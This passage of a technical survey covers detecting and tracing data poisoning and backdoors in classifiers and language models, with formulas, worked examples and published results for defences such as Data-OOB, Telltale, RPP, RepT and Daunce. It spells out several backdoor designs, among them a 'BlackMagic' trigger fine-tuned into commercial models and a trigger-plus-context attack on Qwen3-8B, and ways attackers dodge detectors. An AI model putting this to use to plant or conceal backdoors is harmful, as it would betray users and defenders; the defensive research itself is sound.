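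### Why a group of poisoned examples can look clean

Data-OOB makes no use of clean accuracy, but it can still miss a backdoor. Consider a poisoned example with a false label, and only those trees whose samples leave it out. Suppose a fraction $p$ of these trees has learned the trigger from other poisoned examples. A tree that has learned the trigger predicts the attacker's label with probability 0.9, and any other tree does so with probability 0.1. The expected out-of-bag score is then

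$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p$$

The two probabilities in this illustration are invented. When no tree has learned the trigger, the score is 0.1, lower than the 0.25 that row 2 received for its clerical error. When 80% of the trees have learned it, the score is 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 for row 1, which is correctly labelled.

The change can happen quickly. Suppose a tree learns the trigger once its sample contains at least five different poisoned examples. Each of the other poisoned examples has about a 63% chance of appearing in the sample, which gives:

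| Poisoned examples in the dataset | Share of trees that learn the trigger | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

If the attacker adds eight more backdoored rows, their score changes from one that any inspector would check to one that nobody would. The attacker needs those rows anyway, because a trigger seldom works if few trees learn it. A defender who relies on Data-OOB will therefore tend to catch only the attacks that fail.

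The score of a clean-label poisoned example may never be low. If half the trees would predict row 5's label even without the trigger, row 5's score starts at 0.5 and rises from there.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured nearly the same relationship in neural networks. They put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabelled those images as one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. For each poisoned image, they took the models that had not trained on it and grouped them by how many poisoned images they had trained on. Models trained on more poisoned images favoured the attacker's label more strongly for the unseen image. The outputs for clean images did not change. The researchers measured the model's margin in favour of a label, rather than the share of models predicting it, so the result supports the direction of the illustration but not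 its numbers.

In another of their attacks, which poisoned 5% of the images, the relationship was already flat. A random half of that dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned images, and a few more or fewer made no difference. In the formula, $p$ was presumably close to 1 for every poisoned image, and all of them would have had high out-of-bag scores.

### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

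Khaddaj and colleagues argue that choosing a different score would not remove the difficulty. Classical work on poisoning in robust statistics assumes that most of the data comes from a distribution whose general shape is known, so planted points can stand out. Nobody has a comparable description of the distribution of photographs. Without one, they argue, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

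In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures is more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appears on something else. Yet every altered training picture shows a correctly labelled cat in a hat, which would be reasonable to find in a dataset.

An attacker can sometimes use a natural feature as a trigger without changing the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can push a model towards that class. Deer antlers work in a similar way on CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged every such feature would have to flag ordinary pictures of deer. Similarly, if every borrower at branch 77 really did repay, the rows could be identical whether the branch employed an attacker who selected the records or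 a cautious manager who lent only to safe customers.

It follows that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and describe how each assumption can fail:

- Many defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design poison that mixes with the clean data.
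- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular form, which a hat need not.
- A defence by Jin and colleagues assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. Some clean-label attacks violate this.
- Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack below a certain size can succeed, assume that a model can do well using only common features. Real datasets seem to contain many rare features that matter.

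Data Shapley with clean accuracy as its utility requires a stronger assumption than Jin and colleagues make. It ranks poisoned examples low only if they reduce clean accuracy, whereas Jin and colleagues' assumption also allows poison that has no effect on clean accuracy.

### Finding the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that is either present or absent in an input. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on examples that have the feature, for models trained on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

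$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature, since a few more pictures quickly improve a model's predictions for that breed. Grass is a weak one. If $m$ training examples contain the trigger, and each model trains on a random share $\alpha$ of the data, the assumption is that

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha m)\ \ge\ \delta+s_\phi(\alpha m)$$

for some gap $\delta>0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that is present in $m$ examples.

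They defend this assumption by arguing that it follows from the attack's success. A model trained without poison does not give triggered inputs the attacker's label, and a model trained on all of it does, so the output for that label must rise somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the attacker's first. This argument is sensible, but it shows only that the rise happens somewhere between 0 and $m$ poisoned examples, while the assumption needs it to happen at $\alpha m$.

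Measuring strength directly requires knowing which examples have the feature. To get round this, Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a network's output from the contents of its training set. For each example $z$, the datamodel gives every training example $j$ a weight $w_z(j)$, chosen so that for a random training subset $S'$

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')]\approx\sum_{j\in S'}w_z(j)$$

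where $f(z;S')$ is the output on $z$ of a model trained on $S'$. The weight estimates how much training on $j$ helps the model give $z$ its recorded label.

This is close to data valuation, except that the test inputs are the training examples instead of a clean validation set. If the dataset is poisoned, some of the training examples already contain the trigger, so the defender has triggered inputs but doesn't know which they are.

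Take four rows, where C and D contain branch code 77. The invented weights show how much the row on the left helps the model predict the label of the row at the top:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Rows C and D have no effect on A and B, so a utility based on A and B would give them zero, but they help each other a lot. To score a candidate group, the method averages the weights each member receives from inside the group, subtracts the average weight it receives from outside, and then averages the results across members. For the group {C, D}, member C gets 0.8/2 − 0.1/2 = 0.35 and member D gets 0.9/2 − 0.1/2 = 0.40, so the group scores 0.375. The group {A, B} scores 0.1 and {A, C} scores −0.225, so the method would pick C and D.

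Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this score approximates the strength of the feature that the group shares. They also prove that the poisoned examples are the unique best group of size $m$ among $n$ training examples if

$$\delta>2mC\,\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the datamodels' squared error and $C$ is a constant. This is a demanding condition. With 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the gap $\delta$ has to exceed about $22{,}000\,C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the guarantee applies only if the datamodels are extremely accurate.

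The defender does not know $m$, and finding the best group is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore try several group sizes and search greedily. They start from a random group, repeatedly make whichever swap of one member for one outsider raises the score most, and stop when no swap raises it. They run this search 1,000 times for each size. An example's final score reflects how often it ended up in the chosen group, with smaller groups counting for more. They then delete the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

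The table shows the accuracy on triggered images in their eight experiments, all on CIFAR-10. Higher accuracy is better because it means the trigger no longer works. The column for Jin and colleagues shows results for the defence based on clean accuracy.

| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False label, set-up A | 1.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
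| False label, set-up A | 5% | 12.9% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| False label, set-up B | 1.5% | 49.6% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| False label, set-up B | 5% | 10.7% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean label, images made harder | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean label, images made harder | 5% | 41.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean label, trigger only | 5% | 71.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Clean label, trigger only | 10% | 52.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

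The strongest-feature method disarmed every attack, but it was the best defence only against clean-label poison whose images were unmodified apart from the trigger. The older method did slightly better in the other six experiments. An assumption about clean accuracy can evidently support a good defence, even if ranking single examples by their effect on clean accuracy does not.

In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, a random poisoned image had a 74% to 96% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one. To test their underlying assumption, they calculated the trigger's strength using the true list of poisoned images, and this chance was then at least 97% in seven of the eight experiments. The exception, at 61%, was the false-label attack with 5% poison, where the output had levelled off. Models trained on random halves of the data had all learned the trigger thoroughly, so its calculated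 strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the chance from 61% to 99%. But the researchers found this remedy by examining images they knew were poisoned, which a real defender could not do.

The method also requires much more computation than Data-OOB, with 100,000 trained models per experiment instead of a single ensemble. When it deleted 10% of a dataset with 1.5% poison, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the experiments. The method would delete just as many images from an unpoisoned dataset, because that dataset also has a strongest feature.

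### Poison that shows on clean inputs

Clean validation data is much more useful when the poison changes a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) study this case in language models that summarise documents. Their attacker alters some of the summaries used for fine-tuning, a late stage of training on a small specialised dataset. The altered summaries reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a name or number, or portray a demographic group differently. The attack uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. The poisoned model still scores well on ROUGE, the standard measure of overlap with a reference summary.

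Their defence begins with influence functions. For a training pair $i$ and a clean validation pair $t$, each consisting of a document and its summary, the influence is

$$I(i;t)=-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(t;\theta)^{\top}H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(i;\theta)$$

The gradients $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ show how each pair would change the model's parameters $\theta$, and $H_\theta$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The formula estimates how much the loss on $t$ would change if $i$ were given extra weight. Inverting $H_\theta$ exactly is infeasible for a language model, so a fast approximation, DataInf, replaces the exact calculation.

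They average each training pair's influence over 1,000 clean documents, take the absolute value, and keep the top 20% of pairs. Taking the absolute value departs from data valuation, because a pair becomes suspect if its effect is unusually large in either direction.

The second stage checks the meaning of the remaining document-summary pairs and flags any pair that fails at least one of four checks. One classifier looks for a summary whose sentiment is the opposite of the document's, and another looks for toxic content. A third model scores whether the document supports the summary's facts. The last check counts negative descriptions of each demographic group and looks for a large difference between groups.

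These checks account for much of the method's precision, the share of selected pairs that are poisoned. In the tests with 10% of pairs poisoned, 86% of the sentiment-reversing pairs for one model, BART-Large, were in the top 20% by influence, which gives a precision of 43%. The checks raised it to 95%. Across nine models and all four kinds of attack, precision after the checks was between 86% and 96%. The influence stage does not require knowing the attacker's aim, but the checks cover only the four aims that the researchers tested, so an attacker with a different aim might get past them.

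The recall figures are harder to accept, because Thota and Nilizadeh report 93% for the same model and attack, although only 86% of the poisoned pairs were in the group that the checks examined. They may have calculated recall within that group. If so, the defence found about 80% of all poisoned pairs in this case and about 60% in the worst case, where 71% of the poisoned pairs reached the checks and recall was 84%.

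An attacker can also try to make the poisoned pairs less influential. Spreading them evenly over high, medium and low influence reduced reported recall from 90% to 74% and precision from 89% to 85%.

None of this is likely to transfer to a backdoor. Clean documents reveal the poison here because the model misbehaves on them. If none of the 1,000 documents contained the trigger, the average influence of the poisoned pairs could look ordinary.

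### Detectors built for backdoors

Other researchers look for signs that a model has processed an example differently, rather than estimating the example's value. Their detectors work without knowledge of the trigger, but each has some other requirement.

Gao and colleagues' detector, Telltale, uses each training example's loss, recorded after every pass through the data. With an ordinary backdoor, poisoned examples had lower losses than clean ones. Their losses were often higher with a partial backdoor, which works only on inputs from one chosen class, and always higher with Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs very little poison. A rule that flags only low losses or only high losses would therefore fail on some attacks, much as a rule that flags low data values does.

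Telltale detects poisoned images from how their loss fluctuates during training. It discards the losses from before training levels off, compresses the rest with a small neural network, and applies a Fourier transform, which splits each curve into waves of different frequencies. A clustering algorithm then groups similar curves and flags the outliers. All of these steps matter. Without the Fourier transform, for example, Telltale found 83% of the poisoned images instead of almost all of them, and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean ones.

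With the full method and four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found at least 97% of the poisoned images and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. Performance hardly changed as the share of poisoned images varied from 0.5% to 5%. Narcissus was harder, with only 0.05% of the images poisoned, but Telltale still found 96% of them, while flagging 0.61% of the clean images. Many of its misses were harmless. It missed 67 images poisoned with a trigger that warps the whole image, but the backdoored model did not give the attacker's label to 40 of these. Telltale needs no trusted examples and also worked on audio, on text, and on a model that estimates people's ages from photographs.

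*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a backdoored network gives the same label to very different inputs. For example, it labels some images "bird" because of the bird's shape and others because of the trigger. For each image, the paper's method calculates the direction in which the network's internal activations would have to change to strengthen the recorded label. Images that the network labels for different reasons tend to have different directions.

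They compare each direction with that of a clean reference image from the same class, and look for a class whose directions are unusually spread out, since this is probably the attacker's target. Within that class, they find the image whose direction is farthest from the reference, and give every image $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}}(x)}{\big(1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}}(x)\big)+\big(1-\cos\theta_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)}$$

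where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\theta_{\text{far}}$ are the angles to the reference image and the farthest image. An image that points the same way as the reference gets 1, and one that points the same way as the farthest image gets 0. They remove images with scores below 0.05, then recalculate and repeat.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method found 96.7% of the poisoned images on average and flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the data, a high rate. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the method still found around 90% of the poisoned images under most attacks, while two older detectors found almost none. The method requires at least one clean example per class, and the main tests used ten.

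Both methods rely on the network having learned the backdoor, and so does RPP, the detector of Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*. They add random noise to an input $J$ times and measure how much the predicted class probabilities change:

$$\tilde\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_y\big|p_y(x)-p_y(x+\epsilon_j)\big|$$

Here $p_y$ is the predicted probability of class $y$ and $\epsilon_j$ is the noise. A trigger usually survives the noise, so a poisoned image keeps its prediction and gets a low score. STRIP, described earlier, uses the same stability by mixing inputs together. RPP takes its cutoff from the scores of a set of clean examples. If the defender accepts 5% false alarms and has 1,000 clean examples, the cutoff is roughly the 50th lowest score among them. Lin and colleagues also prove that RPP detects poisoned examples under certain conditions. But the stability may not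 hold for every trigger. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, STRIP found about 1% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images for two attacks whose triggers vary from image to image.

Lin and colleagues designed RPP for unbalanced data, which matters in the lending example. Most borrowers repay, and the attacker wants to relabel defaulters as "repaid", so the attack moves examples from the small class to the large one. They ran this kind of attack on handwritten digits. With the same number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more often as the classes became less balanced, and existing detectors got worse. Activation clustering, which looks for two separate groups within each class, found 62% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. RPP scores each example separately, so it does not need enough examples in every class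 to form groups. Lin and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier detectors, especially on unbalanced data.

SAGE, by Han and colleagues, requires the most unusual starting point, a few examples that an expert has already confirmed as poisoned. The standard set for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Using embeddings from a network trained on a different dataset, SAGE estimates the chance that image $i$ is poisoned from its similarity to the 22 known images:

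$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\,\text{sim}_{ij})\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\,\text{sim}_{ij})}$$

The label $g_j$ is 1 for a known poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest images dominate. SAGE removes an image when $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. With 20 clean images and two poisoned ones, this happens only if the poisoned images receive, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

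Those two images may be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels. SAGE is best suited to a defender who has already found part of an attack, perhaps while investigating an incident, and wants to find the rest.

The table compares the published CIFAR-10 results. The SAGE figures come from attacks without a trigger, and the percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts.

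| Detector | Trusted examples | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telltale | none | 0.05% to 5% | 96% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Activation gradients | 10 clean per class | 5% or 10% | 88% to 100% | 0.01% to 1.1% |
| SAGE | 20 clean, 2 poisoned | 1% | 96% to 100% | 0.6% to 1.0% |

SAGE was less effective against backdoors. In four clean-label attacks that poisoned 1% of the data, it reduced the attack success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. In the three attacks where the attacker also chose which images to poison, only one rival method stopped the trigger more often, and it left clean accuracy at about 50%.

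These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the detectors, because a detector's results can vary widely between studies. Confusion Training, an earlier detector, found only 12% of the Narcissus images when Gao and colleagues tested it with 0.05% poison. When Han and colleagues tested it with twenty times as much poison, it cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 10%. ASSET, another earlier detector, found 91% of the Narcissus images in Gao and colleagues' tests, but averaged 20% across the attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their choice of network was partly responsible.

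Comparing these detectors directly with data values would also require new experiments. Gao, Yuan, Han and their colleagues compared their detectors with other backdoor detectors, mostly on images, while the best results for Data-OOB come from tables with flipped labels. A defender with a table like the lender's could reasonably use Data-OOB to look for clerical errors, but a high score for row 4 would not be evidence that the row is safe.

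## Can poisoned examples be traced from a bad output?

Suppose the lender's model approves an applicant from branch 77 who earns 9,000 and has just started work, and she soon defaults. The lender now has a triggered input and its bad output, even if nobody there suspects the branch code yet. An input together with the output someone wants to explain is called a query.

Data Shapley gives row 4 a value near zero, because it measures how much the row improves accuracy on ordinary applicants, and a backdoor hardly changes that accuracy. Query-based attribution instead measures how much row 4 contributed to this one approval, which may be a lot.

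The lender could keep the Shapley formula and replace $V$ with the model's score for "repaid" on this applicant, but it would then have to compute a new set of values for every query. Leave-one-out needs less computation but misses redundant poison, just as it missed duplicates. If many rows contain the trigger, they cause the bad output together, and a good tracing method has to give them credit even though no single row was necessary.

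### Influence functions and gradient similarity

Influence functions, which Thota and Nilizadeh averaged over clean documents, can also explain a single query $q$. Let $B(q;\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour in question, such as the model's score for "repaid" on the applicant. Training has found parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss. If example $i$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters shift:

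$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(i;\theta)$$

The influence of $i$ on the query is the effect of that shift on $B$:

$$I(i;q)=-\nabla_\theta B(q;\theta)^{\top}H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(i;\theta)$$

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction training on $i$ pushes the parameters. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the curvature matrix in Thota and Nilizadeh's formula. The push moves the parameters only slightly where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data holds them in place, but a long way where the loss is flat. The first factor converts this movement into a change in behaviour. A positive influence means more weight on $i$ would strengthen the bad output.

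Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian:

$$G(i;q)=-\nabla_\theta B(q;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(i;\theta)$$

Up to a constant, this approximates what one extra training step on $i$ would do to $B$. It takes much less compute because it doesn't require inverting the Hessian.

This example uses a lending model with two features, income (+1 for high, −1 for low) and a flag that is 1 for branch 77. The approved applicant's features are (−1, 1), and $B$ is the model's weighted sum of them. For a row labelled "repaid", the push is the row's features multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability of "repaid" for that row. The probabilities below are invented.

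| Training row, labelled "repaid" | Features | $p$ early in training | Similarity | $p$ after training | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4, poisoned | (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Low earner who did repay | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| High earner who did repay | (1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Early in training, gradient similarity ranks the poisoned row first, and accounting for curvature can widen the gap. Few rows come from branch 77, so the loss is fairly flat in the direction of the branch flag. If the curvature is 1 for income and 0.1 for the branch flag, with no interaction between them, the early influence of row 4 is $0.5\times(1+10)=5.5$, while the honest low earner's stays at 0.5.

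After training, the ranking by gradient similarity is wrong. The model fits row 4 so well that the row's gradient is close to zero, so the honest low earner, whose row the model fits less well, ranks first. A score computed from the finished model can therefore miss poisoned examples because the attack has made the model fit them well.

TracIn reduces this problem by adding up gradient similarities from several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), each weighted by the learning rate at the time. With weights of 1 for the early checkpoint and 0.1 for the late one, row 4 scores about 1.00 and the honest low earner 0.57.

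### Comparing representations

Representation similarity ranks training examples by how closely their embeddings at one of the network's layers match the bad input's embedding, usually measured by cosine similarity. It requires no gradients, and it can work well on a backdoor because a trained network often represents triggered inputs similarly. But it ignores the output, so a clean example ranks as high as a poisoned one if their embeddings are equally similar to the bad input's.

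RepT, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, designed for language models, adds information about the output. For each example $z$, it joins two lists of numbers from the same layer:

$$h(z)=\big[\,H_{\text{last}}(z),\ g_{\text{first}}(z)\,\big]$$

$H_{\text{last}}$ is the representation at the last word of the prompt, which summarises the prompt. The gradient $g_{\text{first}}$ shows how changing the representation would make the first word of the response more or less likely. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its $h$ and the query's $h$.

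Ordinary gradient similarity uses the same two ingredients. For a single word passing through a linear layer, the similarity of two parameter gradients is the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the output gradients. RepT adds the two similarities instead. If one gradient shrinks to zero because the model is already confident, the product vanishes but the sum does not, which may partly explain RepT's good results.

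In their backdoor test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, and poisoned 5% of them by putting a fixed token before the instruction and changing the sentiment of the response. They fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the trigger worked on at least 99.2% of test prompts. When RepT traced each bad response back to the training data, its area under the precision-recall curve rounded to 1.000 on all three models. At least 99.7% of the 250 highest-ranked training examples were poisoned. LESS, the best of the gradient methods, reached 0.113 on one model, and most gradient methods scored close to the 0.05 expected from random inspection.

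The gradient methods did better when the poison was a set of plainly harmful requests and answers, with LESS scoring between 0.59 and 0.73. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to response length, because short responses have larger gradients and can dominate the ranking whatever they contain. RepT was also fast, taking 22 minutes for the smallest Llama 2 model, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

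These numbers are remarkable, but the test was easy in that every training example with the prefix was poisoned, so a method that merely recognised the prefix would have scored just as well. The main experiments also test only whether RepT finds the poisoned examples, not whether deleting them removes the backdoor.

### Measuring responsibility by uncertainty

If fifty poisoned examples taught the model what a trigger means, a model trained without all fifty should be unsure what to do with it. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use this idea to score groups of examples. Their InfoLoss for a group $S$ is the rise in uncertainty about the output $f(q)$ when $S$ is missing from the training data $D$:

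$$I(S;q)=\mathbb{H}[f(q)\mid D\setminus S]-\mathbb{H}[f(q)\mid D]=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v_{D\setminus S}}{v_D}$$

$\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $v$ is the variance of the output. An ordinary network gives a single output with no variance, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian process built from the network's gradients, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance. If removing the group raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.04, the score is $\tfrac12\ln 4\approx 0.69$. A greedy search builds the group one example at a time, choosing the example whose removal increases the uncertainty most. This helps when poisoned examples are redundant, because each one matters more once the search has removed some of the others.

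InfoLoss was tested on CIFAR-10 with ten triggers, one for each class. Each trigger was a different three-by-three pattern of black and white pixels in the bottom right corner. The attacker's label was always the next class in the list, so a cat was labelled a deer. The poison made up 1% of the training set, or 50 images per class. For each of 100 triggered test images, a method had to retrieve the 50 training images with the same trigger.

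| Method | Share of the 50 found in its top 50 |
|---|---|
| InfoLoss | 100.0% |
| Representation similarity | 98.5% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% |
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| Gradient similarity, final model only | 1.0% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and corrects them with an approximate curvature matrix. Both TRAK and influence functions failed, even though they did well in another experiment, which tested whether removing the examples a method chose changed the prediction on a clean image. InfoLoss was almost perfect, but a simple comparison of representations was only 1.5 percentage points behind.

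The search probably also covered only a single class of 5,000 images, as in the clean-image experiment. Random choice found about 1% of the poison, but it should find only 0.1% if the candidates are all 50,000 training images. If so, the task was to pick out the images with a corner pattern from others with the same label. Because the variance formula does not use the training labels, InfoLoss, like representation similarity, cannot directly distinguish a poisoned image from an unpoisoned one that happens to show the pattern.

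Daunce measures uncertainty in a way that works without access to the model's parameters. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, fine-tune the suspect model $K$ times on different random samples of the training data, which gives $K$ slightly different models. They then check which training examples have losses that rise and fall together with the loss on the query:

$$I(i;q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(L_i^{(k)}-\bar L_i\big)\big(L_q^{(k)}-\bar L_q\big)$$

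$L_i^{(k)}$ is the loss of model $k$ on example $i$, and $\bar L_i$ is its average over the models. Suppose four models have losses of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on the bad approval. If their losses on row 4 are 0.2, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9, the covariance is 0.19. If their losses on an unrelated row are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, it is −0.003. Models that have partly forgotten the trigger do badly on both the bad approval and row 4, so the two losses rise and fall together. Pan and colleagues prove that, under their approximations, the covariance estimates the influence function without computing a gradient or a Hessian. In practice they use the correlation, so that examples whose losses vary widely don't dominate.

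This made it possible to study OpenAI models whose parameters are secret. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant a backdoor in GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. Of 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 contained the word "BlackMagic" at a random position and were paired with a refusal. The researchers then fine-tuned 50 variants, each on 512 training examples, and calculated the losses from the token probabilities returned by the service. In a stricter setting, they varied the prompt instead of fine-tuning further.

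For a handful of triggered queries, the training examples that Daunce ranked highest did contain the backdoor. This is better than chance, since only one example in ten was poisoned. But Pan and colleagues show sample retrievals rather than a recall figure, so Daunce might have found most of the 500 poisoned examples or only the first few. In a test on CIFAR-10, Daunce's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.13 with the results of actual retraining, where 1 would be perfect. Many competing methods do worse, which suggests that the effect of removing data is very hard to predict.

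### What comparison does a score estimate?

The methods disagree so sharply that at least some of them must be failing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many of the methods estimate different quantities. The usual explanation is approximation error, meaning that they all estimate the same influence but some do it badly. An influence compares the actual model with an imagined one, and it depends on three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data, and how the model responds to that change.

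| Score | Behaviour on the query | Imagined change | How the model responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Output of a linear layer on fixed representations | A push towards the example's representation, ignoring its label | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Usually the loss | Extra weight on the example | One training step |
| TracIn | Usually the loss | Extra weight on the example | Steps summed over training |
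| Influence function | Usually the loss | A tiny amount of extra weight | Parameters settle at a new nearby optimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any | Removal of the example | Full retraining |

They tested the argument on small pictures of clothing with logistic regression, a model simple enough that they could compute many of the comparisons exactly. They compared rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking based on the query's loss and the ranking based on the score of its correct class had a $\tau$ of only 0.41. The ranking after one training step and the influence-function ranking, which assumes that the parameters settle again, were almost unrelated, with a $\tau$ of 0.04. Better approximations would not have made these rankings agree.

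In the most important experiment for backdoors, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. In 500 poisoned examples, the prompt mentioned a "Review Set" and contained a trigger phrase, and the final answer was wrong. Another 500 examples contained the same trigger phrase but mentioned a "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. A method that only recognises the trigger phrase will flag these harmless examples too. The RepT experiment had no examples of this kind.

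The backdoored model gave the attacker's answer on 80.9% of triggered test questions, and its accuracy was about 94% when either the trigger or the review context was missing. The researchers then traced the bad answers with several methods, measuring the behaviour on the query in four ways. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.105 for random inspection. The margin is the score of the attacker's answer minus the score of the highest-scoring alternative.

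| Method | Loss on whole response | Loss on explanation | Score of the bad answer | Margin of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

The columns differ because the poison changes only the final answer and leaves the explanation as it was. A score based on the explanation therefore measures text that the attacker did not change. The loss on the whole response averages the one altered answer with dozens of unaltered words. A score based on the bad answer alone measures the behaviour that the attacker wanted.

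The best choice reversed in a separate test with correct answers but mismatched explanations. Gradient similarity scored 0.596 using the loss on the explanation and 0.242 using the answer margin. The best choice also depends on the method. With mislabelled photographs, switching from the loss to the score of the correct class raised TracIn's result from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered the result of an influence-function approximation from 0.535 to 0.421. A method's poor published result may therefore only mean that it was used to explain the wrong behaviour.

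The differences between the rows fit the lending calculation. TracIn uses checkpoints from training, while gradient similarity uses the model after it has learned the trigger. The Llama-3.1-8B result somewhat supports this explanation. That model learned the backdoor less thoroughly, with an attack success rate of 49%, so its poisoned examples probably still had sizeable gradients. Gradient similarity using the bad answer scored 0.448, about the same as TracIn's 0.464. On Gemma-2-9B, where the attack succeeded 82.7% of the time, TracIn led again, by 0.855 to 0.260. Three models are too few to show whether the explanation is right, and Li and colleagues do not test it directly.

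Representation similarity scored 0.492 on Qwen3-8B, but the result varied greatly across three training runs. Innocent examples with the trigger made up 21% of its top 500, twice their share of the data. They made up 0.1% of the top 500 for TracIn when it used the score of the bad answer. Results again differed on the Llama model, where representation similarity was the best method, at 0.626.

The researchers also found that representations are far more useful when combined with information about the outputs. In the test with wrong answers and no trigger, representation similarity alone scored 0.100. Weighting it by how training on each example would change the output, and by how the query's output depends on the model, raised the score to 0.984. The score depended on the layer and fell to 0.320 at the last one. These results support the reasoning behind RepT, although RepT uses a different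 formula.

Tracing depends on using the right query. Removing the trigger from the test questions lowered TracIn's score from 0.872 to 0.308, even though the query still used the attacker's answer. Keeping the trigger but using the correct answer gave 0.061. The lowest possible score with 10% poison is about 0.05, so nearly all the poisoned examples must have been at the bottom of the ranking, as expected for examples that push the model away from the correct answer. A defender who knows only what the model should have answered could presumably start from the bottom of the ranking instead.

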